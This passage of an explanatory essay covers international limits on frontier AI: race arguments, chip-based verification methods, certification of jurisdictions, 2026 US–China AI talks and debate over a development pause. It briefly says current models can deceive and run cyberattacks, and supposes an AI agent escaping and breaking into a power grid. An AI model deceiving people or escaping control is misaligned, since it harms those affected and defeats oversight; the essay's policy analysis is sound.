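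Some writers doubt that countries are in such a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. If a small lead brings little lasting power, the payoff table overstates the value of racing. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could itself encourage governments to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder.

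### How states could check each other

Some limits would be much easier to verify than others. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, followed by an agreement to test models before release, then a speed limit on self-improving AI, and finally a general slowdown or pause.

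Most proposals for verification rely on chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make the best ones.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips and where they are | Smuggled chips and those sold before the registry began | Could start with sales records; remote location checks are new |
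| Data centre inspection | Whether a site contains the declared equipment | Undeclared sites and the protection of secrets | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Workload checks | Whether chips are training a prohibited model | Disguised or divided training runs | Mostly research |

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional, so the software is of little use against a state that wants to hide its chips. Large data centres are easier to find. One with 100,000 leading chips uses more than 100 megawatts, and satellites can often see the buildings and power equipment.

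Inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing without exposing the model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 in which chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer later gives a record of the training run to inspectors, who repeat small parts of the run and check that the results match the fingerprints. They then compare the total computation with the number of chips. A developer that had secretly trained another model would have trouble accounting for all its chips' time.

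In a 2025 RAND report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If three independent layers each had a 15% chance of catching a cheater, together they would have a 39% chance, above the 30% threshold in the earlier example. But Baker and colleagues warn that most of the technology has not been built or tested against determined opponents.

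Counting chips would also be a poor way to enforce a speed limit on self-improvement. Developers can make faster progress with better algorithms, and a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to run thousands of automated researchers. Amodei's embedded evaluators might notice the difference, but a state would have to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable companies.

### Certifying jurisdictions

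In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify states whose laws and regulators met them. Each state would supervise its own companies. International bodies already monitor how well states supervise airlines and fight money laundering.

Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. This would give uncertified states a reason to join, and no world regulator would have to inspect every developer.

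These penalties would work best against a small state that needs foreign chips and customers. They would be weaker against the United States or China, since few countries could afford to stop trading with either. The scheme also does not cover military AI, so a government could move a restricted project into its armed forces. Singapore's proposed UN convention could provide a political basis for certification, but it would face the same difficulty with the largest powers.

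### US–China talks in 2026

American and Chinese diplomats had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This agreement limited one use of AI and was close to the easiest kind on Amodei's list.

In September 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries had held AI talks alongside trade negotiations. During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence". Naharnet's *China,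 US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs".

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power grid, American officials could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But the channel would not make the agent less likely to escape.

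In October the United States and China discussed making AI cooperation one of the outcomes of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the United States hoped to set up a way for the two countries to notify each other of risks and to exchange standards for testing models. On 24 November the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. In the accompanying article, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government had publicly proposed a joint limit on development.

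### The case for and against limits

Supporters of limits want time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers now. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A shared limit would also let a careful developer slow down without falling behind a careless one.

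Delay could also do harm by postponing medical advances. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about three million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.04 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. By this rough arithmetic, even a small reduction in that risk would justify a year's delay. It is harder to tell whether delay would reduce the risk at all, since developers might waste the time or a less careful country might take the lead.

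Unilateral limits are the most vulnerable to competition from rivals. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones at hacking by less than a year, so American developers that paused for a year could lose their lead. Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little advantage, and he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China. The restrictions might protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they also give China less reason to join one. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

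Limits could also concentrate power. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected that a few powerful labs in one country would decide how fast the technology advances. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Governments would gain power as well, because officials who can see and control every large group of chips could use this against political opponents or foreign competitors.

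An unrestricted race could concentrate power even more than a limit would, if the first company or state to build self-improving AI left everyone else behind. The danger of a limit depends heavily on who sets it. A legislature could restrict only the most advanced models and leave smaller developers free to catch up. But the leaders' advantage would then shrink, giving them a stronger reason to cheat.
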